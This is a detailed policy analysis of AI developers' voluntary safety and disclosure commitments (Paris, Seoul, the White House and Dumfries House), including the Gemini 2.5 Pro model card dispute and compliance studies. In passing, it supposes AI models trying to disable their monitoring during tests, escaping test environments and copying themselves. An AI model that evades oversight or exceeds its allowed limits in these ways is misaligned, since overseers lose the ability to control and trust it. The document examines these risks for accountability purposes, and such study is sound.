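The word "known" limits the promise on risks to what a developer has already found out. A company that has never tested whether its model can help someone grow a dangerous virus has nothing to disclose about that risk. Elsewhere in the Call, developers recognised the importance of internal rules that require "rigorous internal red-teaming", but they did not promise to carry out any particular test.

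It is uncertain whether the disclosure must be public. ABC Color, reporting on the French presidency's communiqué, wrote that developers would inform people "publicly", but the English clause does not contain that word. The signatories used "publish" for evaluation findings and "disclose" for capabilities and risks, so a developer that had sent its government a confidential letter could argue that it had kept its promise. Still, the commitment is probably to disclose publicly, because the communiqué suggests that the hosts expected this and developers normally publish such information in model cards.

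Unlike the G7 governments in the Hiroshima code, the signatories also did not link disclosure to a model's release. Their promise could therefore cover unreleased models, which also have capabilities and risks. A company could reply that the developers expressly included "training and internal use" when they promised to build in ways of shutting models down, and would have done the same for disclosure if they had meant to. Even if the promise does cover unreleased models, a developer could wait until release to disclose anything and say it never agreed to do so sooner.

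#### Whether the qualifiers apply to disclosure

In the same sentence, developers also promise to support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The sentence ends with a further qualification, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

The phrase "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" comes after the "and" that joins the two promises, directly before "support", so it limits only the promise on evaluation. A developer could cite it to refuse an evaluator access to a harmless model, but not to conceal what a dangerous model can do.

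The words at the end are harder to interpret because they follow a comma and so could apply to both promises. In Facebook v. Duguid (2021), a case about automated phone calls, the US Supreme Court held that a phrase after a comma applied to both of the verbs before it. A company's lawyer could add that "as appropriate" would be redundant if it covered only evaluation, because the developers had already qualified that promise with "where appropriate". On this reading, the developers promised to disclose only what was appropriate and consistent with their existing practices, so they might not have to disclose anything new.

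The closing words more naturally apply to evaluation alone. "Existing arrangements" fits the agreements that several developers already have with government testing institutes, and the repetition looks like a product of hurried bargaining. BetaKit and the French presidency both summarised the disclosure promise without any qualifier. The presidency's summary is only weak support, though, because it also left out the qualifiers on evaluation, where they certainly apply.

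If this reading is correct, the disclosure promise has no exception, but it does not require developers to publish a model's outputs. The California developer whose unreleased model wrote working attacks on eight of 200 widely used programs could disclose that the model has this ability without publishing the attack code, because the code is an output and not a description of what the model can do. The developer could not, however, cite commercial secrecy to justify saying nothing about the ability.

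### How the clause compares with Seoul

The Paris promise is worded more strongly than clause VII of the Seoul commitments, which makes exceptions for risk and commercial secrets. The promise also concerns the model's risks directly, whereas clause VII concerns how a company has carried out its safety policy.

Clause VII is easier to check because it builds on a document that each company had to publish by a certain date. If a company's safety framework requires cyber tests before every release, readers can check whether the company reported running them. Readers of the Paris Call have no such document to check against, so they can't tell whether a developer that discloses three risks knew of two more.

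The companies made another promise in Seoul that is closer in content, affirming best practices that include publicly reporting capabilities and limitations. In Paris, they added known risks to what should be reported but omitted the word "publicly".

The Call meets the four premises about as well as the Seoul commitments do. Developers made a commitment, and it concerns their own conduct. It is definite enough that disclosing nothing would be a breach, but it would be hard to judge whether partial disclosure was enough. There is little sign that the companies meant to be legally bound, and Global News described the text as non-binding. National law may still attach consequences to a public promise.

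### The other disclosure provisions

Several more parts of the Call concern information, and the verbs vary a good deal.

| Provision | Who acts | Verb | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Frontier developers | "commit to disclose" | Not stated |
| Support for independent evaluation | Frontier developers | "commit to", where appropriate | Evaluators |
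| Non-sensitive evaluation findings | All signatories | "agree to publish" | The public |
| Incidents and warning signs | All signatories | "recognize the value of" | Companies and governments |
| Reporting lines that protect internal researchers | Frontier developers | "recognize the importance" | The company itself |
| Whistleblower channels | Governments | "commit to offer" | Not stated, presumably authorities |

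#### Evaluation findings and the public repository

Governments and companies agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. A standard format would be useful because developers now test their models differently. If one company gives its model ten attempts at a hacking task and another allows a hundred, their success rates can't be compared directly. Global News suggested that comparable results could be clearer than the "cryptic warnings" that companies often issue about their own products.

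The format does not exist yet, and the signatories did not decide who would design it or run the repository. They said the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government testing institutes, might help make results more comparable. The repository "could" include red-teaming protocols, risk assessments and stress-test results, so one with test methods but no results would still fit the description.

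The signatories did not say who decides which findings are sensitive. If a developer withheld a worrying result, a government institute that had tested the same model might publish it, unless its agreement with the developer required confidentiality.

#### Incidents and early warnings

The signatories opened the passage on incidents by stating that policymakers, researchers and developers "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". In the sentence that explains what this involves, however, they only "recognize" the value of improving existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which leaves them free to decide that it would not. News reports understandably relied on the opening statement, and BetaKit wrote that the companies had committed to providing early warnings.

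The signatories were more ambitious in the range of events they covered than in the verb they chose. They included serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI systems, and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". A precursor could be a near miss, such as a model that tries to switch off its monitoring during a test and fails. Developers may see many such events before one causes damage. The Call for Control, seven weeks earlier, mentioned only serious incidents.

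The information would pass between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments, but the public is not listed as a recipient. Confidential reporting makes sense while a flaw remains unpatched, but the signatories did not provide for publication afterwards. They also put off deciding how to classify incidents, so two companies could report the same kind of event differently, or one could decide not to report it.

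#### Whistleblowers

Governments committed to offer whistleblowers, including employees, secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". Companies only recognised that internal governance should include reporting lines that protect researchers, and did not promise to refrain from retaliating.

Suppose an engineer in Paris believes that her employer has hidden a dangerous test result. France has promised her a channel for reporting it, and to fully keep that promise, it would have to protect her from dismissal and from a lawsuit over her confidentiality agreement. The US government has made no such promise to an engineer with the same concern at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. He could perhaps write to the French authorities, but they could not protect his job in California.

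#### Compliance with safety standards

The signatories also "commit to ensure strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. This commitment could eventually matter more for disclosure than its wording suggests. If an authority recognised a voluntary standard that required incident reports within three days, a signatory developer would arguably have promised to follow it, even without a law. The commitment could therefore become more specific without a change to its text. A developer could still dispute which country's authority was competent, especially if it was based in one country and sold its model in another.

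### Criticism and the case for the Call

According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety organisation CeSIA said that the Call "lacks teeth". Stanciuc noted that the signatories had set no shared risk limits. Before the Paris meeting, CeSIA had predicted in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* that companies would abandon, bypass or ignore voluntary principles. It wanted an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with common red lines and the means to verify that developers respect them. It also cited 145 professors in Germany who had called for binding safety rules.

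Florian Martin-Bariteau, the Ottawa law professor who wanted regulators to follow up on the Call, told Global News that voluntary standards had not worked before. He cited Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a shooter killed several people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier without alerting the police. It is unclear whether the Call would have changed that, because a user's violent plans are neither a cyber incident nor a failure to control an AI system. They might count as a precursor signal of serious harm, but the signatories only recognised the value of sharing information about such signals.

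He also thought that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, did not seem to like "actual regulators". Carney's government has reasons to want AI companies to succeed. Shortly before it signed the Call, it announced a C$1.6 billion investment in Cohere. The Canadian government would be best placed to object if Cohere failed to disclose a known risk, but it would also be one of Cohere's investors.

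The main argument for the Call is that no state or company can manage these risks alone. Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments from everyone present on independent and public risk assessment, sharing alerts after serious incidents, and making developers accountable (NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026)). On accountability he went further than the text, in which policymakers recognised a need for legal frameworks clarifying responsibility for large-scale damage but did not commit to passing any.

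Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that other leaders stressed practical cooperation. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of his country's AI Security Institute. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured closer exchanges on risk assessment but said states could oversee models in different ways. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, welcomed the involvement of business leaders.

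This case has some merit even without penalties. If Anthropic and OpenAI published results from the same tests in the same format, customers and journalists would notice when a competitor's results were missing. This would put the most pressure on companies that had signed, but it might also affect Google and Meta. It depends on the signatories agreeing on a format, though, and Libnanews noted that the French communiqué included neither a timetable nor sanctions. The critics have a stronger argument about known risks, because outsiders cannot notice that a company has left out a risk they have never heard of.

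### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six weeks before the Paris meeting, Google and Meta joined Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a different text, a national agreement with President Trump called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, or the White House Accord. Duball describes a four-point plan in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies are to adopt controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (how far it behaves as its developer intends). They are also to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. Outside parties are to evaluate the companies, and an independent board-level committee is to review internal progress reports on the controls.

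The company's staff report to a committee of its own board. This could improve safety if the committee asks hard questions, but according to Duball, the public has no right to see the reports. If an outside auditor found that a model had escaped its test environment twice, the company could still meet its commitment by telling only the committee.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that "this is a start".

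Unlike the Paris Call, the Accord now has deadlines. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse cites a report by the news site Semafor that the companies and the White House task force on AI have agreed on dates for four of the commitments. Companies should have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls these deadlines binding but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

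The dates make part of the Accord easier to check than the Paris promise. On 1 January, for example, a journalist can ask Meta whether it has an outside evaluator. But all four deadlines concern teams, partners, controls and committees, so a company could meet them all without telling the public anything about a model.

### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss how to keep AI under human control. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran confidential talks that led to ten principles, which it published on 4 December. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and OpenAI attended the launch at Buckingham Palace.

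Reports disagree on whether the companies signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the "signatories", but adds that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), which also relies on the BBC, reports that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but that none formally signed. Royal sources apparently took the companies' role in the drafting and presence at the launch as a sign of voluntary support. Freedom Bunker is a little-known website, so its account needs some caution, but it fits the foundation's aims. According to the launch statement, reprinted in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the principles are not meant "to prescribe a regulatory system". The safest description is that the companies agreed to the principles and may not have signed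 anything.

The difference matters little for disclosure, because the principles contain hardly anything that a developer could breach. Freedom Bunker reports that the document contains no reporting requirement. Under the principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", which describes the system more than its developer. A chatbot that tells users it is a machine and shows how it reached an answer might qualify, even if its developer had published no test results.

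The principles are stricter about what AI should never do. They call for international agreement on red lines covering biological weapons, AI that copies itself on its own, and attacks on critical systems.

### The British plan for a G20 agreement

Burnham wants such an agreement within a year. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that AI had reached a "tipping point" and that Britain would use its G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement. According to WSOC-TV, the presidency begins in January 2027, and Burnham hopes leaders will ratify the agreement at their Manchester summit that November.

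The United States and China, whose absence most weakens the Paris Call, both belong to the G20 and could join a text adopted in Manchester. But the group works by consensus, so either government could block a clause. Given Trump's opposition to international controls, Burnham may get both signatures only by asking for less than the companies promised in Paris.

It is also unclear what he means by "ratify". G20 leaders usually adopt political declarations, which do not need ratification. A treaty would still need national ratification and legislation before it affected developers.

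In the remarks reported so far, Burnham has spoken of keeping humans in control but not of requiring developers to disclose what they know. An agreement on control would probably need disclosure too. To enforce a ban on models that can copy themselves without permission, for example, governments would have to learn which models had done so in testing, and the developers would usually be the first to know.

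## How the declarations are cited as grounds for disclosure

Campaigners, journalists and legislators who want developers to disclose more already cite the declarations, whatever their legal force. They can do so in three ways. First, they can cite a declaration as a legal source, claiming that it requires a developer to disclose something. Only this use depends on an intention to be legally bound. Second, they can cite it as evidence of what governments and companies accept as good practice. They can do this even against a developer that never signed, and the evidence is strongest when developers actually follow the practice. Third, they can cite it as a developer's public promise and hold the developer to it, which requires a signature and reasonably clear wording.

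### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented case concerns Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson said that the company had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was "experimental". As TIME later described her explanation, Google meant to release such models in a limited way, collect feedback, and publish a card at the production launch. But days before Doshi's statement, Google had offered the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

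Google published the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The company reported that it had evaluated the model before release and that the model broke content rules slightly less often than an older one. It named the model's main safety limitations as a "preachy" tone and a tendency to refuse harmless requests. It listed tests for severe risks but gave no results, and it did not mention outside testers. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

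On 28 April Google added results for severe risks and mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the details. In a test of autonomous hacking, the model solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. It also reached an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, which Google sets well below the level it considers dangerous. The first card had covered the model's tone but included none of these results.

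The dispute revived on 29 August, when the campaign group PauseAI UK released an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Sixty British lawmakers had signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, and the published list later grew to 63. The signatories sat at Westminster and in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

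Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It also told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the institute had received the model only after the release on 25 March.

TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, incorrectly date the Seoul summit, where the promise was made, to February 2024. The summit took place in May 2024.

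### The case against Google, premise by premise

PauseAI acknowledges in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background document for the letter, that the commitments were voluntary and that no jurisdiction enforced them. Its case therefore depends on Google's public promise. PauseAI has to show that Google made the promise, that the promise covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, that the March release counted as deployment, and that Google then broke the promise.

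Google was one of the original signatories, so there is little doubt that it made the promise. The model was also clearly a frontier model, because Google called it its most advanced for complex tasks. Other companies can sometimes avoid the promise by denying that a model is a frontier model. Nolan reports that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", since some of OpenAI's other models did better on many tests.

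#### Whether an experimental release is deployment

At Seoul, the companies did not define deployment. Doshi's explanation suggests that deployment begins with the production launch, after the experiment. The lawmakers argued that a company has deployed a model once "anyone on the internet can use" it. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory, compared Google to a carmaker that invites the public to report back when the brakes fail.

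The lawmakers have the better argument. The harm a model can do depends on who can use it, not on what its developer calls it, and a release to hundreds of millions of people is hard to describe as limited. Google's documents also undermine the distinction. For the "Preview" card of 16 April, Google tested a version whose technical name marked it as experimental, and in May it renamed that model "Experimental (03-25)".

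#### Clause I: assessment before deployment

Even if the release counted as deployment, as the critics argue, clause I requires a company only to assess a model's risks before deploying it. The company does not have to publish the assessment at that point. Google said from the start that it had tested the model before release. PauseAI relies on the fact that the card came out late and did not mention external testing, so it claims only that Google violated the spirit of the clause.

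Google's statement to TIME gave the critics better evidence. If the UK institute received the model only after the release, Google cannot have considered the institute's results beforehand. But the companies promised only that they "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and Google did not say when other testers, such as Apollo Research, had received the model, so it might have had their results before the release.

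The card of 9 May may support a stronger complaint than the one PauseAI made. Google explained that it tests for severe risks at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability, and that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. It did not date the tests on Gemini 2.5. If they came after the model's release on 25 March, Google had relied partly on tests of its predecessor when releasing it. That would be a weak way to assess the risks of "that model", in the wording of clause I, especially since Gemini 2.5 then reached an early-warning threshold.

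The first card is evidence against a breach of clause I, because Google listed its severe-risk tests among the evaluations it ran "prior to release". The May version omits those words, perhaps only because Google reorganised the passage. A breach is possible, but the public evidence does not establish one.

#### Clause VIII: explaining who else was involved

PauseAI claims that Google "explicitly violated" clause VIII by not stating whether governments had taken part in testing, even when reporters asked. In that clause, companies promise to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing risks, but they set no deadline. The promise also refers to the process of assessing "their AI models and systems", in the plural, so a company could argue that one general explanation covers all its releases and that it owes reporters no answer about any particular model.

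That defence works only if the company treats its models alike. Nolan and Kahn note that Google had given the UK institute earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate. People who knew this could easily have assumed that the institute had also examined the new model before its release, and a general description of Google's practice would have left them with that false impression.

The missing deadline does not allow a company to wait forever. People expect a promise with no date to be kept within a reasonable time, and lawyers apply a similar rule to many contracts. Three weeks might be reasonable for an explanation of outside testing, but five months is hard to defend, particularly after journalists have asked about it directly.

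Google gave a partial explanation in April when it mentioned unnamed testers. In the May card it added that outsiders had tested the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but that it was reporting only its internal results. The outside testers covered chemical risks, for which Google did not run its own open-ended assessments. The public could therefore learn that outsiders had examined these risks, but not who they were or what they had found.

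Baroness Kidron, who signed the letter, wanted to know who the testers were. Clause VIII does not require results and does not clearly require names. But its first example of outside actors is governments, and the phrase "third party external testers" does not show whether a government was among them. PauseAI therefore has a fairly strong claim that Google did not fulfil its promise until August. The word "explicitly" is too strong, because the claim depends on reading a reasonable deadline into the clause.

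#### Whether late disclosure cures the breach

Google supplied much of the missing explanation when it named testers in August. Clause VIII has no deadline, so Google could say that it had kept its promise late rather than broken it. However, an explanation given to a magazine after 60 lawmakers complained is a poor substitute for one in the model card. It also came too late for a company that had to decide in April whether to let the model work on its software.

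Late disclosure cannot cure a breach of clause I, because developers promised in that clause to assess a model's risks before deploying it. A developer that deploys a model without doing so breaks that promise, even if a thorough report a month later shows that the risks were low.

The lawmakers' demands show how much the companies left open at Seoul. They asked Google to define deployment as public access, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and state for each model which agencies and independent testers were involved and when. Much of this would be new. If Google accepted, the next dispute would be far easier to settle, because critics could compare two dates instead of arguing about what "deployment" means.

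#### How the promise grew in the retelling

Critics and reporters often described the Seoul commitments as stricter than they are. TIME and Nolan both wrote that companies had pledged to publicly report their risk assessments. In the text, companies promise to report publicly on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Transparency about risk assessment falls under clause VII, which has exceptions. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), about a demonstration outside the company's London office, describes the promise as one of "full transparency".

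MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025) also simplified the facts, saying that Google released the model "without a safety evaluation". The lawmakers had complained that no evaluation report accompanied the release, which is a different claim and much easier to defend. Such overstatements make it easy for a developer to truthfully deny the accusation without addressing the actual complaint.

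### Other promises cited against developers

Nolan and Kahn cited two more texts against Google in April. One was Google's promise at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on its major public releases, including the safety evaluations it had conducted. This domestic pledge fits the complaint better than the Seoul commitments do because it links a report to a release, though it sets no deadline.

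Nolan and Kahn also wrote that Google had committed to comply with the Hiroshima code. No company had signed that code, so Google's report under the OECD's questionnaire is firmer evidence that it accepted the code. Without such evidence, a critic can cite the code only as a sign of good practice. Nolan and Kahn quoted the code's general heading on public reporting, but the passage asking for a transparency report on every significant new release is more useful.

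Bankston used the broken promises to argue for legislation. If companies could not meet "even their most basic safety and transparency commitments", he told Nolan and Kahn, lawmakers would have to develop enforceable requirements. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, similarly called for "real regulation" in comments to TIME. Neither man treated a declaration as a legal source, and both arguments would be weaker if it were one, because a new law would then be less necessary. The lawmakers came closest to legal language when they described transparency as "required" by paragraph VIII, but the complaint they based on it was about trust.

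The reports that prompted Computer Weekly's question to the British ministry also concerned a public promise. Four major developers had promised at Bletchley to give early access to their models, and Politico reported that three had not yet done so by late April 2024. Outsiders could check for themselves whether a model card was missing, but for early access they had to rely on what people inside the companies or the institute told a reporter.

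### Declarations that cite earlier declarations

Governments usually cite earlier declarations to show continuity. In the Seoul Declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders say they are "building on" the work done at Bletchley. In the annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, they also acknowledge a statement on safety testing that the chair issued at Bletchley.

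The Paris Call, as published by the Élysée, states that the companies' Seoul commitments, among other efforts, had "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation". This passage is more useful to critics because it refers to companies' promises and not only to government statements.

This passage acknowledges that earlier efforts were useful, but it does not renew the Seoul promises. Hugging Face and Synthesia, which signed in Paris but not at Seoul, did not take on clause VIII by acknowledging this. The passage matters slightly more for Anthropic and OpenAI, which signed both texts and would find it awkward to argue that the Seoul commitments lapsed when the 2025 Paris summit ended. It does not help a case against Google, which did not sign the Call.

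A reference to the Seoul commitments in another voluntary text is some evidence of accepted good practice, but it does not make them a legal source. In the version published by the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories plan a common framework for evaluation "building on existing frameworks", so they evidently thought the earlier work worth keeping.

Governments do not cite the earlier texts consistently, which weakens the evidence. According to Brookings, the nine declarations that G7 leaders adopted at Evian do not mention the Hiroshima Process, although the OECD had updated its questionnaire only weeks earlier. The leaders may have been busy with other subjects, such as child safety, but the omission makes it harder to present the G7's own code as a settled international standard.

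### Safety frameworks that name Seoul

Developers cite the declarations too. Microsoft and Amazon published their first frontier safety frameworks in February 2025, as the deadline set at Seoul approached, and both linked the frameworks to the commitments they had made there. A developer's own citation is better evidence than a critic's, because a company that has presented a framework as its way of meeting a commitment can hardly claim later that the commitment did not apply to it.

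These citations support treating the Seoul text as a public promise. They do not show that the companies considered themselves legally bound, since companies also keep voluntary promises to protect their reputation or discourage regulation.

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, months before the Seoul commitments. Google released its framework in May 2024 and updated it in February 2025, according to the Google card. The Seoul summit and its deadline fell in those same months, but that does not prove that they prompted the release or the update.

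The older frameworks also show that leading developers considered it sensible to publish their safety policies before being asked to at a summit, so the Seoul text both recorded and encouraged an existing practice. Someone could cite these frameworks against a developer that signed nothing, as evidence that its competitors managed to publish a policy. They are weaker evidence for disclosing test results and incidents, where it is harder to show a common practice.

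### Legislative findings, recitals and hearings

Legislators have relied more on developers' practice of publishing safety frameworks than on the declarations. In 2025 California passed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI developers. Legislators wrote in its findings that major developers had already voluntarily adopted safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The findings do not mention Seoul. In June 2025, an expert report commissioned by the state's governor had recommended more transparency, based partly on experience with other industries, such as tobacco and energy.

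California's finding is a clear example of using voluntary conduct as evidence of good practice. It also helped answer the objection that publishing a framework is impossible or ruinously expensive, since a developer that has published one for two years cannot easily argue this. The legislators also argued, as Bankston did about Google, that voluntary reporting had proved too uneven to rely on.

European legislators borrowed more directly from an international text, the Hiroshima code, though they did not name it. In recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, they referred to risks that "international approaches" had identified, then listed chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Much of the list follows the code almost word for word, including a warning about a chain reaction that could affect "an entire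 city".

Article 56 of the same act requires the EU's AI Office to take international approaches into account when helping to draw up codes of practice. The drafters of the code for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, could therefore use ideas from Hiroshima or Seoul without treating either text as binding. A recital likewise helps judges interpret an act but does not create a duty by itself. If a European regulator asks a developer about self-replication, its authority to do so comes from the act's articles, even though the G7 governments described the risk first.

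Legislators can also cite a declaration at a hearing. A US senator could read clause VIII to an executive and ask which outsiders tested the company's latest model, and when. Reporters have put similar questions to Google, but a congressional committee can subpoena a witness to appear. Anyone who knowingly gives false information on an important point to a committee's investigation also risks prosecution under US criminal law, even if they are not under oath. That law would require the executive to answer truthfully, and the Seoul commitment would make it hard to call the question unreasonable.

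## Whether developers disclose what they promised

Critics picked Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google had visibly released it without a model card, so the case is poor evidence of how developers usually behave. A better test checks every company that made a set of promises against the whole set. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which covers 16 companies and the eight commitments they made to the White House, mostly in 2023.

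### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Their promises included having testers attack their models, sharing information about risks, reporting publicly on what their models can do, and protecting unreleased model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

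The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each using words from the original text, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. They then searched what each company had published up to 31 December 2024 and gave it one point for each indicator for which they found enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, which would cause a judge the same difficulty.

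The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17%. Elsewhere in the paper the researchers put this average at 22.9%, but 17% fits their other figures. Three companies met two of the three indicators for weight security, eleven met none, and the remaining two can have met only one each, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48.

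A company that scored zero may still guard its weights well but publish nothing about how, partly because the details would help a thief. The researchers counted undisclosed compliance as no compliance, although only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, promised publication. Their method can also be too generous. They relied on the companies' own documents and did not use leaks or press reports, so a company could earn a point with a false claim.

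The scores on public reporting are the fairest, because a company that published nothing in this category had broken its promise. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models, and all but Apple described unsuitable uses. But OpenAI, the top scorer, did not earn the points for reporting limitations and appropriate uses, although it had affirmed at Seoul, seven months before the cut-off date, that good practice includes reporting both.

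Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored the point for sharing information with government, because both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. Other companies may have shared test results with government without saying so publicly.

The overall average also slightly overstates the companies' performance. They scored 92% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of them had nothing to label because they made no models of that kind.

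These figures cover promises the companies made to one government, so they are not a compliance rate for the international declarations. Only ten of the 16 companies also signed the Seoul commitments, one of them after the study's cut-off date. The White House commitments do not include a safety framework or risk thresholds, which are central to the Seoul commitments. The study also includes no company from China, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates, where seven of the 20 Seoul signatories are based.

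### How many Seoul signatories have published a framework

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework in March 2025. The number was still twelve nine months later, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The other eight signatories, including all three from China, had not published one.

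| Position in December 2025 | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something related | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| Published no framework | 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

How to count the two companies in the middle row is a matter of judgement. METR notes that IBM summarised its existing AI governance without explaining how it would manage severe risks, and that Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Both companies promised at Seoul to focus on severe risks, and neither document does, so eight is the better count, although it would be wrong to say that IBM published nothing.

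The evidence for 2026 covers fewer companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) examined seven of the 20 signatories, using evidence up to 3 June. Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) still had no published framework, almost 16 months after the deadline. The other six signatories without a framework in December 2025 could have published one since. The evidence available in December 2026 therefore shows only that at least twelve of the 20 have published a framework and that Mistral AI and Z.ai had not done so by June.

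Mistral AI may have a framework that the public cannot read. It signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which requires developers of the riskiest models to write one. If Mistral has shown its framework to regulators, it is more open than it appears, but it still has not kept its Seoul promise to publish one.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also gives the number twelve, but for companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. Because this figure includes updates to older documents, it is not a second count of the companies that complied with the Seoul commitments.

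### What the broader indices measure

The Future of Life Institute grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, covering much more than their frameworks. Its staff collected the evidence, and seven outside experts awarded grades from A to F. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed.

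The overall grade is a poor measure of disclosure because it also reflects factors like a company's military work and how its models perform on safety tests. The information sharing grade is a better measure. Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five a D or D-. But two of its ten indicators are whether a company answered the Institute's survey and whether it endorsed an Institute-organised call to prohibit superintelligence, so a developer could publish every test result and still do badly on both.

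The Institute campaigns for limits on AI, which is a reason to read its grades with some care, though it publishes the evidence behind them. It acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is closer to a pure measure of openness. It has 100 indicators on how a company built its model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed some of the indicators and added companies that disclose little, including xAI and DeepSeek. The drop therefore does not by itself show that developers became less open after Seoul. Many of the indicators also cover topics that the declarations hardly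 mention, such as training data, so a company could lose points for disclosing less about its data even while reporting more about its model's dangers.

### Publishing a policy and following it

A published framework shows that a company has a policy, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether its staff follow it. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. The institute based Anthropic's listing on the company's own survey response.

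A published framework can omit something the developer promised to include. The Institute's reviewers found that xAI had thresholds but no procedure connecting them to decisions about releasing a model. xAI has published a framework, as it promised, but by the reviewers' account it has not kept its promise to set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold.

Companies can also change the policy. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

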